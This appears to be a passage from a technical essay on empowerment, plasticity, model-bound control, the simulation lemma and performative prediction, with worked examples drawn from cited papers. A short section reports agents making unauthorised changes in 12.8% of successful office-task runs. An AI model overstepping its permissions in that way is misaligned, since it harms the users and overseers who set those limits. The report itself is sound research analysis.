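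Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. In the open, the robot can reach 13 squares in two steps, which gives 3.70 bits. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 squares, empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits over one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits over ten. If the agent had enough steps to reach every square from every other, it would have log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere, and empowerment would give it no reason to prefer one place to another. In their review *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

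### Finding the maximum

When actions have uncertain results, counting outcomes is not enough. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe in steps:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observations it leads to and the average over all actions. This measures how distinctive its results are.
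3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence in bits, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the mutual information stops rising.

In the corner, each of the robot's five actions starts with a probability of 0.2. Three of them leave it in place, so it stays there with probability 0.6, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The divergence is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits for each of those three actions and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits for each of the two that move it. After one round of reweighting, the three actions that leave it in place have a combined probability of 1/3 and the other two have 1/3 each, which raises the mutual information to its maximum of 1.58 bits.

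Suppose a lamp is off and a noisy button lights it on only half of presses. Pressing the button half the time transmits 0.311 bits. The algorithm converges on pressing it 40% of the time, which transmits 0.322 bits. With a reliable button, the maximum would be 1 bit.

The calculation is slow over long horizons because the algorithm has to evaluate every possible sequence of actions. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences.

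### What the agent knows and what it believes

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can distinguish before it acts. If the pull-cord lamp is equally likely to be on or off, an agent that can't see it has no empowerment, while one that looks first can choose the result and has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy with proving that, in general, an agent that distinguishes more states of its surroundings has at least as much empowerment on average. This supports the claim that an agent's model limits its influence, since a coarser representation can reduce what the agent can bring about even when its actions work equally well.

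An agent that calculates its own empowerment has to use its world model in place of the true p(o|a). If the robot in the sealed cell doesn't know about the walls, it will calculate 2.32 bits instead of 0. An agent that believes the unreliable button always works will calculate 1 bit instead of 0.32. An agent can also underestimate its empowerment. If the robot in the open wrongly believes there are walls above it and to its left, it will calculate 1.58 bits instead of 2.32, and may never try two moves that would have worked.

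But the two figures can agree even when the model is badly wrong. Suppose somebody swaps the robot's wires, so that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left, and the robot doesn't know. It still calculates 2.32 bits, which is correct, because its five actions still lead to five different squares. Yet whenever it tries to go left, it goes right. Empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent's actions can select between. It doesn't depend on which action leads to which outcome, but the agent has to know this to control the outcome.

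### Three levels of agency in a maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to measure agency. Their agent minimises expected free energy in a simplified version of the maze with a cue, where one arm always gives cheese, the other always gives a shock, and the cue is an arrow pointing to the cheese. Once the agent enters an arm, it makes the same observation whatever it does next.

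| Situation | What the agent expects from its actions | Empowerment | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| In either arm | The same observation from every action | 0 bits | Zero agency |
| At the start | Cheese or a shock from either arm, an arrow from the cue | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| After seeing the cue | Cheese from one arm, a shock from the other, an arrow from the cue | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | High agency |

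At the start, the two arms count as one action, because the agent has the same expectations of both.

Wilson and colleagues used the same agent in all three cases and fixed its beliefs about transitions to the true probabilities. Only its location and what it had seen varied, although they describe the cases as phenotypes of agency that result from manipulating the agent's generative model. The value falls to 0 because the arm is a trap. The rise from 1 to 1.58 bits comes entirely from knowledge, since an agent that already knew where the cheese was would have 1.58 bits at the start.

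They take the rise as support for the general hypothesis that exploring increases empowerment. That holds in this maze, but in the earlier version, entering an arm also taught the agent something about which arm was good, and left it with no way out. Reading the sign about an irrelevant coin toss would give the agent information but no new options.

The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues designed their smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about.

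They also mention that the definition assumes the agent is free to choose any action, but an agent with preferences is not. A footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere, but will shoot. If we count only the actions an agent would really take, the agent that pursues its goal most consistently has no agency. For example, an agent that loves cheese always has 0 bits, because it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

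Wilson and colleagues conclude that as empowerment increases, AI governance has to shift from physically constraining systems to shaping their preferences. Their maze gives little support for this, because the agent moves from intermediate to high agency by looking at an arrow, and a locked door would stop it equally well before and after it looks.

### Plasticity, the reverse flow

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a measure of *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. A boiler on a timer has no plasticity because nothing it could observe would change what it does.

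Both measures use *directed information*, which counts only what earlier events in one sequence reveal about later events in another:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Capdepuy used directed information to extend empowerment to agents that respond to feedback while they act, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts. To define plasticity, Abel and colleagues later measured directed information the other way, from observations to actions, and took the maximum over a set of environments. In a given environment, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity.

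An agent's empowerment and plasticity provably limit each other. Over any period, the mutual information between its actions and its observations is the sum of the information flowing from actions to observations (empowerment) and from observations to actions (plasticity). This sum can't exceed the maximum information that either sequence can carry. For example, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, empowerment and plasticity over ten steps add up to at most 10 bits.

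Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light comes on at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not affect it. In the last room the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse has nothing to learn from it. In the rooms between, the mouse can do some of both. The limit on combined learning and control applies only within one period, so the mouse could learn in the first room and later use the lever in the last. Csaky proves a similar limit for an agent whose sensing and acting share one interface. A wider interface allows more of both.

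The trade-off is between flows of information, and an agent can have complete control with no outward flow. When a controller pulls the lamp's cord only if the lamp is on, one bit flows inwards, from the lamp to the action. Nothing flows outwards, because the lamp ends up off whether or not the controller pulled the cord. A different controller could use the same cord to leave the lamp on or off, so the maximum outward flow over all controllers is still 1 bit. The theorem applies to the information that a particular agent actually transmits, so it doesn't show that an agent must give up control to learn.

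Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Unlike the constitutive claim, this definition does not mention a model. They acknowledge that every agent in a fully deterministic environment has zero plasticity, because its past actions determine what it observes. By symmetry, an agent that follows a fixed, deterministic rule has zero empowerment if one considers only its own policy. A thermostat in a draughty house would then not count as an agent, though it would if one considered every way of operating the heater, so the result depends on which version of empowerment one uses.

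### Estimates for language-model agents

Nobody can list all the web pages that a language-model agent might reach, or all the ways of describing them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore use records of what agents did to estimate *effective empowerment* instead. This is the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the present state and the agent's actual policy. They train neural networks to match later observations to earlier moments, once with the action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two results shows how much information the action carries about the later state.

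In two text games small enough for direct calculation, the estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, rewards fell, and effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

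Results in more realistic settings were mixed. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three areas, but the two were unrelated in the fourth, online shopping. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all four areas the correlation was only 0.39. In airline customer service, models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their rewards. In a retail version the order was reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures are more useful for judging the method than for judging current agents.

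The result was clearer in another test, where an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score reflects errors in the approximation.) The method thus detected that logging in gave the agent more power, although nobody had specified that logging in mattered.

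Effective empowerment also depends on the variety of goals in the data. If an agent always did the same thing in the same state, its actions would carry no extra information and it would score 0, however well it performed. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents many different goals.

### Influence without success

A robot in the middle of the grid has 2.32 bits of empowerment whether it plans a route, moves at random or never moves. The measure therefore can't show whether the robot has a goal. High empowerment also doesn't mean that the robot is about to reach a goal. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options. In Wilson and colleagues' maze, the cheese is in a trap, so such an agent would visit the cue and learn where the cheese was, but wouldn't go to get it.

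*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) relates a person's empowerment to their success at reaching goals. The person has one of several possible goals, and a robot affects what they can do. The paper links empowerment to success through *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and what happens. If people usually reach whichever goal they pursue, an observer can usually infer the goal from the result, so a high success rate guarantees some goal revelation. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, because the goal can affect events only through the person's actions. Success at many different goals therefore requires empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee goal revelation, and goal revelation doesn't guarantee success.

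Their first counterexample has four goals, three steps and a board with seven switches. One robot lets the person flip the switches but blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the board but lets the person reach any one goal at any step, or none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore leave the switches free and block the goals.

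Such cases may be unusual. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of the environments. Two unrelated measures would have the same best state only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Empowerment is a fairly good guide when every outcome could be someone's goal.

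In the second counterexample, a person has one of two goals, and an interface delivers the requested one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the connections, so that each request leads to the other goal, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but a person who keeps making the same requests never succeeds. This person lacks a correct model, as the robot with crossed wires did. Knowledge wouldn't help the person at the board of switches, but a person who found out about this swap could request the opposite goal and again succeed 90% of the time.

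## What can an agent not control when its model is coarse or wrong?

The person with swapped connections doesn't know which request leads to which goal. An agent can also fail because it can't tell which situation it is in. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. The robot had no way to treat hair and dust differently, so a better motor would not have helped.

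Representation-bound control, the claim that an agent can reliably steer only what its internal state distinguishes and predicts, starts from this limit. Let m be the agent's internal state, including its memory, and let π(a | m) be the probability that it takes action a in that state. If the agent is in state m whether the environment is in s₁ or s₂, then for every action a

p(a | s₁) = p(a | s₂) = π(a | m)

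If an agent's model doesn't distinguish state s₁ from state s₂, the agent may choose its action by tossing a coin, but it can't make the coin more likely to come up heads in s₁ than in s₂. This follows from the definitions, whatever the agent's goal. How much worse the agent does as a result depends on how much the best actions in the two states differ.

Suppose a heating controller stores only the latest temperature, which is 18 degrees, and can run the heater on low or high. The hallway door is open on 30% of evenings with that reading.

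| | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut (70%) | 20 degrees, no loss | Too warm, loss of 4 |
| Door open (30%) | Too cold, loss of 10 | 20 degrees, no loss |

A controller that knew about the door would lose nothing. One that doesn't know, and chooses "high" with probability q, has an average loss of

0.7 × 4q + 0.3 × 10(1 − q) = 3 − 0.2q

The agent minimizes its expected loss by always choosing "high", which gives a loss of 2.8. In general, the minimum expected loss is the smaller of P(s₁)L₁ and P(s₂)L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are the losses from taking the wrong action in each state. The agent also can't reach 20 degrees reliably. If it chooses "high" with probability q, it succeeds with probability q when the door is open and 1 − q when the door is shut, so it can't succeed more than half the time in both cases.

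### Reaching a target without knowing where one is

A three-state example from Cifuentes counts against the strong form of the claim. The agent starts in state 1 and has to reach state 3. Only action a takes it from state 1 to state 2, and only action b takes it from state 2 to state 3. States 1 and 2 produce the same observation, so a deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches state 3. An agent that chooses between a and b at random reaches it with probability 1. If the wrong action leaves the agent where it is, this takes four steps on average.

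One bit of memory is also enough. An agent that remembers whether it has already moved can take a and then b, and arrive in two steps. Its success is consistent with the claim, because its internal state distinguishes states 1 and 2 even though its sensors do not.

The random agent is a counterexample to the strong form. Its internal state is the same in states 1 and 2, and it predicts nothing, but it always reaches the target eventually. It succeeds because it has unlimited time and can recover from its mistakes. With a limit of two steps, it would succeed only a quarter of the time. No policy without memory would do better, because a policy that takes action a with probability q succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4.

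A more defensible version of the claim is therefore that an agent can reliably succeed in two situations that require different actions only if its internal state differs between them. This version covers only whether the agent distinguishes the situations, not whether it must also make predictions.

### How small errors grow

An agent can distinguish every state and still predict badly what its actions will do. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, is the standard result on how much reward an agent can lose this way. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the *discount factor*, then the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). This is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and it is also roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead.

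Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, measured by *total variation distance*, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any set of next states. If the model has the rewards right, the lemma limits the error in its estimate of any policy's value to

γδ / (1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

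1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Their proof tracks how much the model's probability distribution over states agrees with the world's. Both start in the same state, so they agree completely at first. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the agreement, so at least (1 − δ)^t remains after t steps. With an error of 1% per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The original proof instead adds another 1% of disagreement at every step, so after 100 steps it allows for more disagreement than is possible.

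| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original bound for a 1% error | Improved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The constants vary between papers. Lobel and Parr sum the absolute differences between probabilities, which gives 2δ, so a 1% error in the table is 0.02 in their notation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma with an extra factor of two. For γ = 0.99, that version would allow an error of 198 in a value that can't exceed 100.

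The bound cannot be tightened without more assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it walks along a ledge. Its model predicts that it will never fall, but it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, after which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the ledge is worth 100 according to the model, but its true value is 50.3. If a safe path nearby were worth 90, the robot would still choose the ledge and lose almost 40. Better sensors would not help, since the robot already knows it is on a ledge. In general, an agent that follows the best policy according to its model loses at most twice the bound.

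### Why a complete model is unnecessary

The simulation lemma describes the worst case, and many model errors don't change what an agent chooses. Suppose an action leads to states A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that these states are worth 10, 10 and 0. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 puts 30% of the probability on the wrong state. But the action has a value of 8 under both sets of probabilities, so a planner would make the same choice with either.

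Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a definition. Planners often evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*, which replaces the value of a state with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

v(s) ← E[r + γ v(s′)]

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 2,000 probabilities. A single value function places only 100 conditions on them, one for each combination of state and action, so many wrong models are equivalent to the true one. Each additional linearly independent function rules out more wrong models, and 20 such functions, with policies that cover every action, leave only the true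 one. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an observer can recover the whole transition function from an agent's choices only if the agent pursues many goals.

The disadvantage appears when the goal changes. If state B becomes worthless, the action is worth 5, but the model above still assigns it a value of 8.

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea by limiting the size of the models they trained. On small tasks such as moving between four rooms, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible. The advantage was especially large for the most limited models. Grimm and colleagues also interpret MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go, as using a form of value equivalence, because its model predicts values and moves.

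Current robot models can be control-oriented in a different way. In *K-PWM*, Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce sensor readings, so it is not strictly value equivalent. But they restricted its dynamics so that, for any fixed action, the next internal state is a linear function of the current one plus noise, which lets a planner try many action sequences quickly. They trained the model on only 15 recorded trajectories per task and had four simulated robots trace circles, using the same planner for every model.

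| Model | Panda arm, error in mm | TIAGo++ | ALOHA 2 | Allegro Hand | Planning time per step, in ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-PWM | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 5.6 to 22.0 |
| DeepKoopman | 7.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 4.9 to 7.9 |
| RCE | 6.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 11.1 to 31.3 |
| MTS3 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 94.4 to 98.0 |

The models' errors are fairly similar, but their planning times differ more. MTS3 was the most accurate of the older models in a separate prediction test, but it would be too slow for real-time use because the robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds. Here, a model's structure affected control more through speed than through accuracy. But the robots only had to follow a path, which doesn't show whether such simple dynamics are good enough for gripping or pushing things.

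### Plans that exploit the model's errors

A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick one that its model overrates. A longer search finds better plans but also larger errors. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and the model's errors in rating them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of 10 plans is then overrated by 1.5 on average, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by 3.2.

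*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested plans made with published world models that predict the future as features of camera images. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to these, and repeats. The researchers carried out the plan from every round. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted result kept getting closer to the goal. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

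This happens often but not always. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner later lost between 0 and 68% of the problems it had solved. In six of the combinations, it lost 8% or less.

The model's own predictions were almost useless for detecting the bad plans. Restricting the actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss in the door task only from 52% to 37%. Tian and colleagues found a check that worked better. They trained a small network to infer the agent's action from two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match. This raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. Part of the problem was that some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and a model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

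These figures are for plans the agent carries out without making new observations. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube and the agent could replan as it went, the check raised success from 70% to 81%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains the model further on the unusual situations its planner leads it into.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a model rating one policy above another that is really better. It proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, a model that treats some unequal policies as equal must also rank others in the wrong order, unless it rates all policies the same. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

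The theorem says nothing about the size of the reversals, and tiny ones are harmless. The paper therefore also derives a *safe horizon*, the furthest an agent can look ahead without any risk of a reversal in which the true difference and the predicted one both exceed ε:

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

This formula is Lobel and Parr's bound solved for the horizon. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps for a model with 1% error and about 33 steps for one with 0.1% error. Making the model ten times as accurate thus only triples the safe horizon. Many models will do better, because the formula allows for the worst possible errors.

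### Agents smaller than their world

An agent can't escape these limits by acquiring a complete model, because it is part of the environment. An agent with n bits of internal state has 2^n possible internal states. If the rest of the environment contains even one independent bit, the whole environment, including the agent, has at least 2^(n+1) possible states, so the agent can't distinguish all of them.

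*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. One possible environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Any agent occupies finitely many cells, so the grid always has more capacity than the agent.

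According to the *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out in 2024, an agent may be too small relative to its world to learn the best fixed policy and should keep adapting instead. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent's task as choosing which information to take in, keep and discard. For example, a heating controller may not have enough memory to store how a house loses heat in every kind of weather. But it can store the current rate of heat loss and update it every day, which may be enough to control the temperature all year.

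More capacity does not guarantee that an agent will keep adapting. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep networks with only linear layers did better as they grew. Language-model agents have a related difficulty. In 36% of the relevant episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), they described their environment the same way before and after it changed.

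The counting argument proves that every agent misses some distinctions, but an agent may not need the ones it misses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a compression, under finite computing resources, of how the physical world changes, and requires it to cover only the possibilities that matter for action.

### Control without knowledge, and influence without control

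Some methods work in every state, so the agent doesn't need to know which state it is in. In Cifuentes's example, suppose again that the wrong action leaves the agent where it is. The agent can then reach the target from either state 1 or state 2 by taking a and then b, because it is always in state 2 after the first move. A funnel similarly guides a marble to the same hole wherever the marble lands. These cases are compatible with the defensible version of the claim, since the different states don't require different actions. But they depend on actions leading from different states to the same state, which doesn't happen in many environments.

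Control built in by evolution or a designer, as in a thermostat, is a more serious exception to the rule that an agent must predict. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars could detect the birds but lacked the information that edging forward would startle them into moving, so engineers added it. Because the engineers had made the prediction, the car might then need only a simple rule.

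Designers can also change the environment instead of the agent, as *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) proposes. If a robot dirties a rug when it pushes a box across the floor, somebody can roll up the rug. The robot then does no damage, even though its model still doesn't include rugs. But designers can only prepare for problems they foresaw, and evolution can only prepare agents for conditions that past generations encountered.

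*Side effects* are influence without control, so they are consistent with the claim. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through puddles and splash pedestrians. If its model doesn't include wet pedestrians, the car can't choose a route or speed to avoid splashing them, but it can still splash them. A coarse model therefore limits what an agent can control but not the damage it can do, and a faster car with the same model would make the splashes worse.

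An agent may also cause side effects that its model represents. A robot may observe that it has scratched a wall, but it has no reason to avoid doing so again unless its objective penalises scratches. An agent can also succeed at its task while causing side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of 11 leading language models on office tasks, the agents made unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved their goal.

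## Is a system trained only to predict an agent?

A language model begins as a pure predictor. During *pretraining*, its developers have a neural network assign probabilities to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. They then adjust the network's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The fact that rooms cool when somebody leaves a door open helps predict text about heating, so the network can learn a good deal about how the world works. But people wrote the text beforehand, so the network can't change what it is predicting, much like Csaky's observer at the weather station.

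### Learning without acting

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, compare generative AI with living things as active inference describes them. Both have generative models, but an animal's model has to capture and control what the animal will sense as a result of its own actions. Because an animal can intervene in the world, it constantly tests its model, which the researchers consider essential to genuine understanding.

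In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), Clark notes that seeing his cat is correlated with seeing his furniture, but neither causes the other. Treading on the cat's tail, however, causes the scratch that follows, and a creature that has to act needs to distinguish correlation from causation. Text offers only "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of what actions do. Clark compares a language model to somebody who has the results of every past experiment but cannot run a new one.

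Clark adds that many of our predictions are about our own bodies, such as when we will be hungry, and matter because they keep us alive. This may bear on whether anything matters to a language model, but it has little to do with control, since a chess program can influence a game without bodily needs.

The argument about causes is stronger, but it depends on what the text contains. Somebody who reads the report of a randomised trial can learn that a drug works without treating a patient. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, accept that a system might not need to act to learn if its data were large and varied enough, but they suspect that such a system could not go beyond what people already know and have expressed.

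Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, doubt that predictors and agents differ fundamentally. They describe language models as atypical active inference agents. Training corresponds to perception, and the text a model produces corresponds to action because it has effects. People carry out the plans it suggests, other software takes its output as input, and websites publish what it writes. Some of this ends up in the training data of later models. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a fast route back from action to perception, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

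Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this loop, from the loosest to the tightest. A model's published output could enter its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune the next version on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from its users' responses. They mentioned minimal versions of the loop, such as web search and training environments in which a model's actions affect its reward. They expected commercial pressure to tighten the loop and make the models more like agents.

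The minimal versions have since grown the most. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. A model might try to repair a program, run it, read the error message and try again, receiving a reward if the program passes its tests. The model's own actions determine what it reads next, and their results change its weights. When people use the finished model, it can still act through its tools and see the results, though its weights usually stay fixed. It can therefore run experiments, which Clark's reader of old results could not. The 2024 objection still applies to networks that have only been pretrained, but it no longer describes the leading models. Kulveit and colleagues were right about the direction, although this kind of training rewards completed tasks rather than accurate predictions.

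Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) still raise the objection in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They describe the training of robot models as still mainly passive, with a typically much shorter interactive stage, and consider it unclear whether this approach will run into a fundamental limit. A short interactive stage may be enough, however, if it corrects the particular mistakes that passive data produce.

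### Observed and chosen actions

One such mistake is to confuse an observed action with a chosen one. Suppose a language model learns from transcripts of a support line for people who have lost their internet connection. The fault is in the router half the time and in the laptop the other half. The technicians have a diagnostic screen, which the transcripts leave out, and in 90% of cases they tell the caller to restart the faulty device. Restarting the faulty device works 80% of the time, while restarting the other one works 20% of the time, because some faults clear up by themselves.

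In the transcripts, the advice to restart the router therefore works with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now the model takes the calls, without the screen. If it gives the same advice, the probability is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

With s for the fault, a for the advice and o for the result, the two calculations are

p(o | a) = Σ p(s | a) p(o | s, a)

p(o | do(a)) = Σ p(s) p(o | s, a)

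In Judea Pearl's work on causation, do(a) means that somebody sets the action regardless of what normally leads to it. The formulas differ only in the probability of the fault. A technician's advice is evidence about the fault because the technician has seen the screen, but the model's own advice is not.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows that a system which predicts the next action and then takes it can mistake its own actions for evidence about its task, and calls this a delusion. The table shows how the delusion develops if the model recommends restarting the router twice and neither restart works. It gives the probability that the fault is in the router, assuming each recommendation and each restart is an independent try.

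| | Model treats its advice as evidence | Model treats its advice as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After recommending the router | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the first failure | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| After recommending it again | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| After the second failure | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The deluded model is more confident after two failures than after one. It also gives worse advice. After the first failure, restarting the laptop has a 0.68 probability of working and restarting the router again has a 0.32 probability, but the model still favours restarting the router.

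The remedy is for the system to treat its own past actions as interventions, so that it learns only from their effects. *Shaking the foundations* notes that this requires a causal model or suitable training signals. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a language model's output becomes part of its input, with nothing to mark it as the model's own. They compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own movements as caused by someone else, and suggest helping models distinguish their own words from the user's.

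The delusion occurs only if there is a hidden common cause. A passive predictor would learn the right probabilities if the transcripts included the diagnostic screen, or if the technicians had chosen their advice by tossing coins. The model can also learn them by acting. When it handles calls itself, no hidden screen influences the advice, so it records the correct success rate of 50%. A hundred such calls would be enough to distinguish 50% from 74% fairly reliably. This is good evidence that acting teaches something passive data may not, but it also suggests that a system can sometimes learn it quickly.

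### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can also affect the world without choosing any action besides its prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. If a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts that they may default, the rate makes default more likely. A forecast of light traffic on a road makes light traffic less likely, because it attracts drivers.

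Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that it need not. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows when somebody publishes it. The forecast comes true if

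ŷ = R(ŷ)

If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one such *fixed point* exists. The graph of R runs from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal.

For example, suppose a video site predicts how likely a visitor is to watch a certain video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. With the numbers chosen to match an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the true probability is

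R(ŷ) = 0.6 + 0.2ŷ

If the site starts with a forecast of 70%, then 74% of visitors watch. The site retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% watch. The next forecast leads to 74.96%, and with further retraining the forecast settles at 75%, where it is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data its forecasts produce would leave it unchanged.

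Retraining converges here because the outcome moves only a fifth as far as the forecast. If drivers overreact to traffic forecasts, so that traffic moves further than the forecast did, each full retraining overshoots by more than the last. A forecaster that corrects itself only slightly each day can still converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, much more generally, that any method converges to performative stability if it learns as the data arrive and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

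A predictor can be stable without having found the best available outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. The bank sees its customers default as predicted, and does not find out how many would have repaid at a lower interest rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the stable prediction stays the same no matter how strongly predictions affect the data, and can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

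### When influence becomes steering

The video site influences its visitors, but its retraining never compares the effects of one forecast with those of another. It fits each forecast to data that it takes as given. Suppose the site instead looks for the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, including the forecast's effect on visitors. That error is

R(ŷ)(1 − R(ŷ)) + (R(ŷ) − ŷ)²

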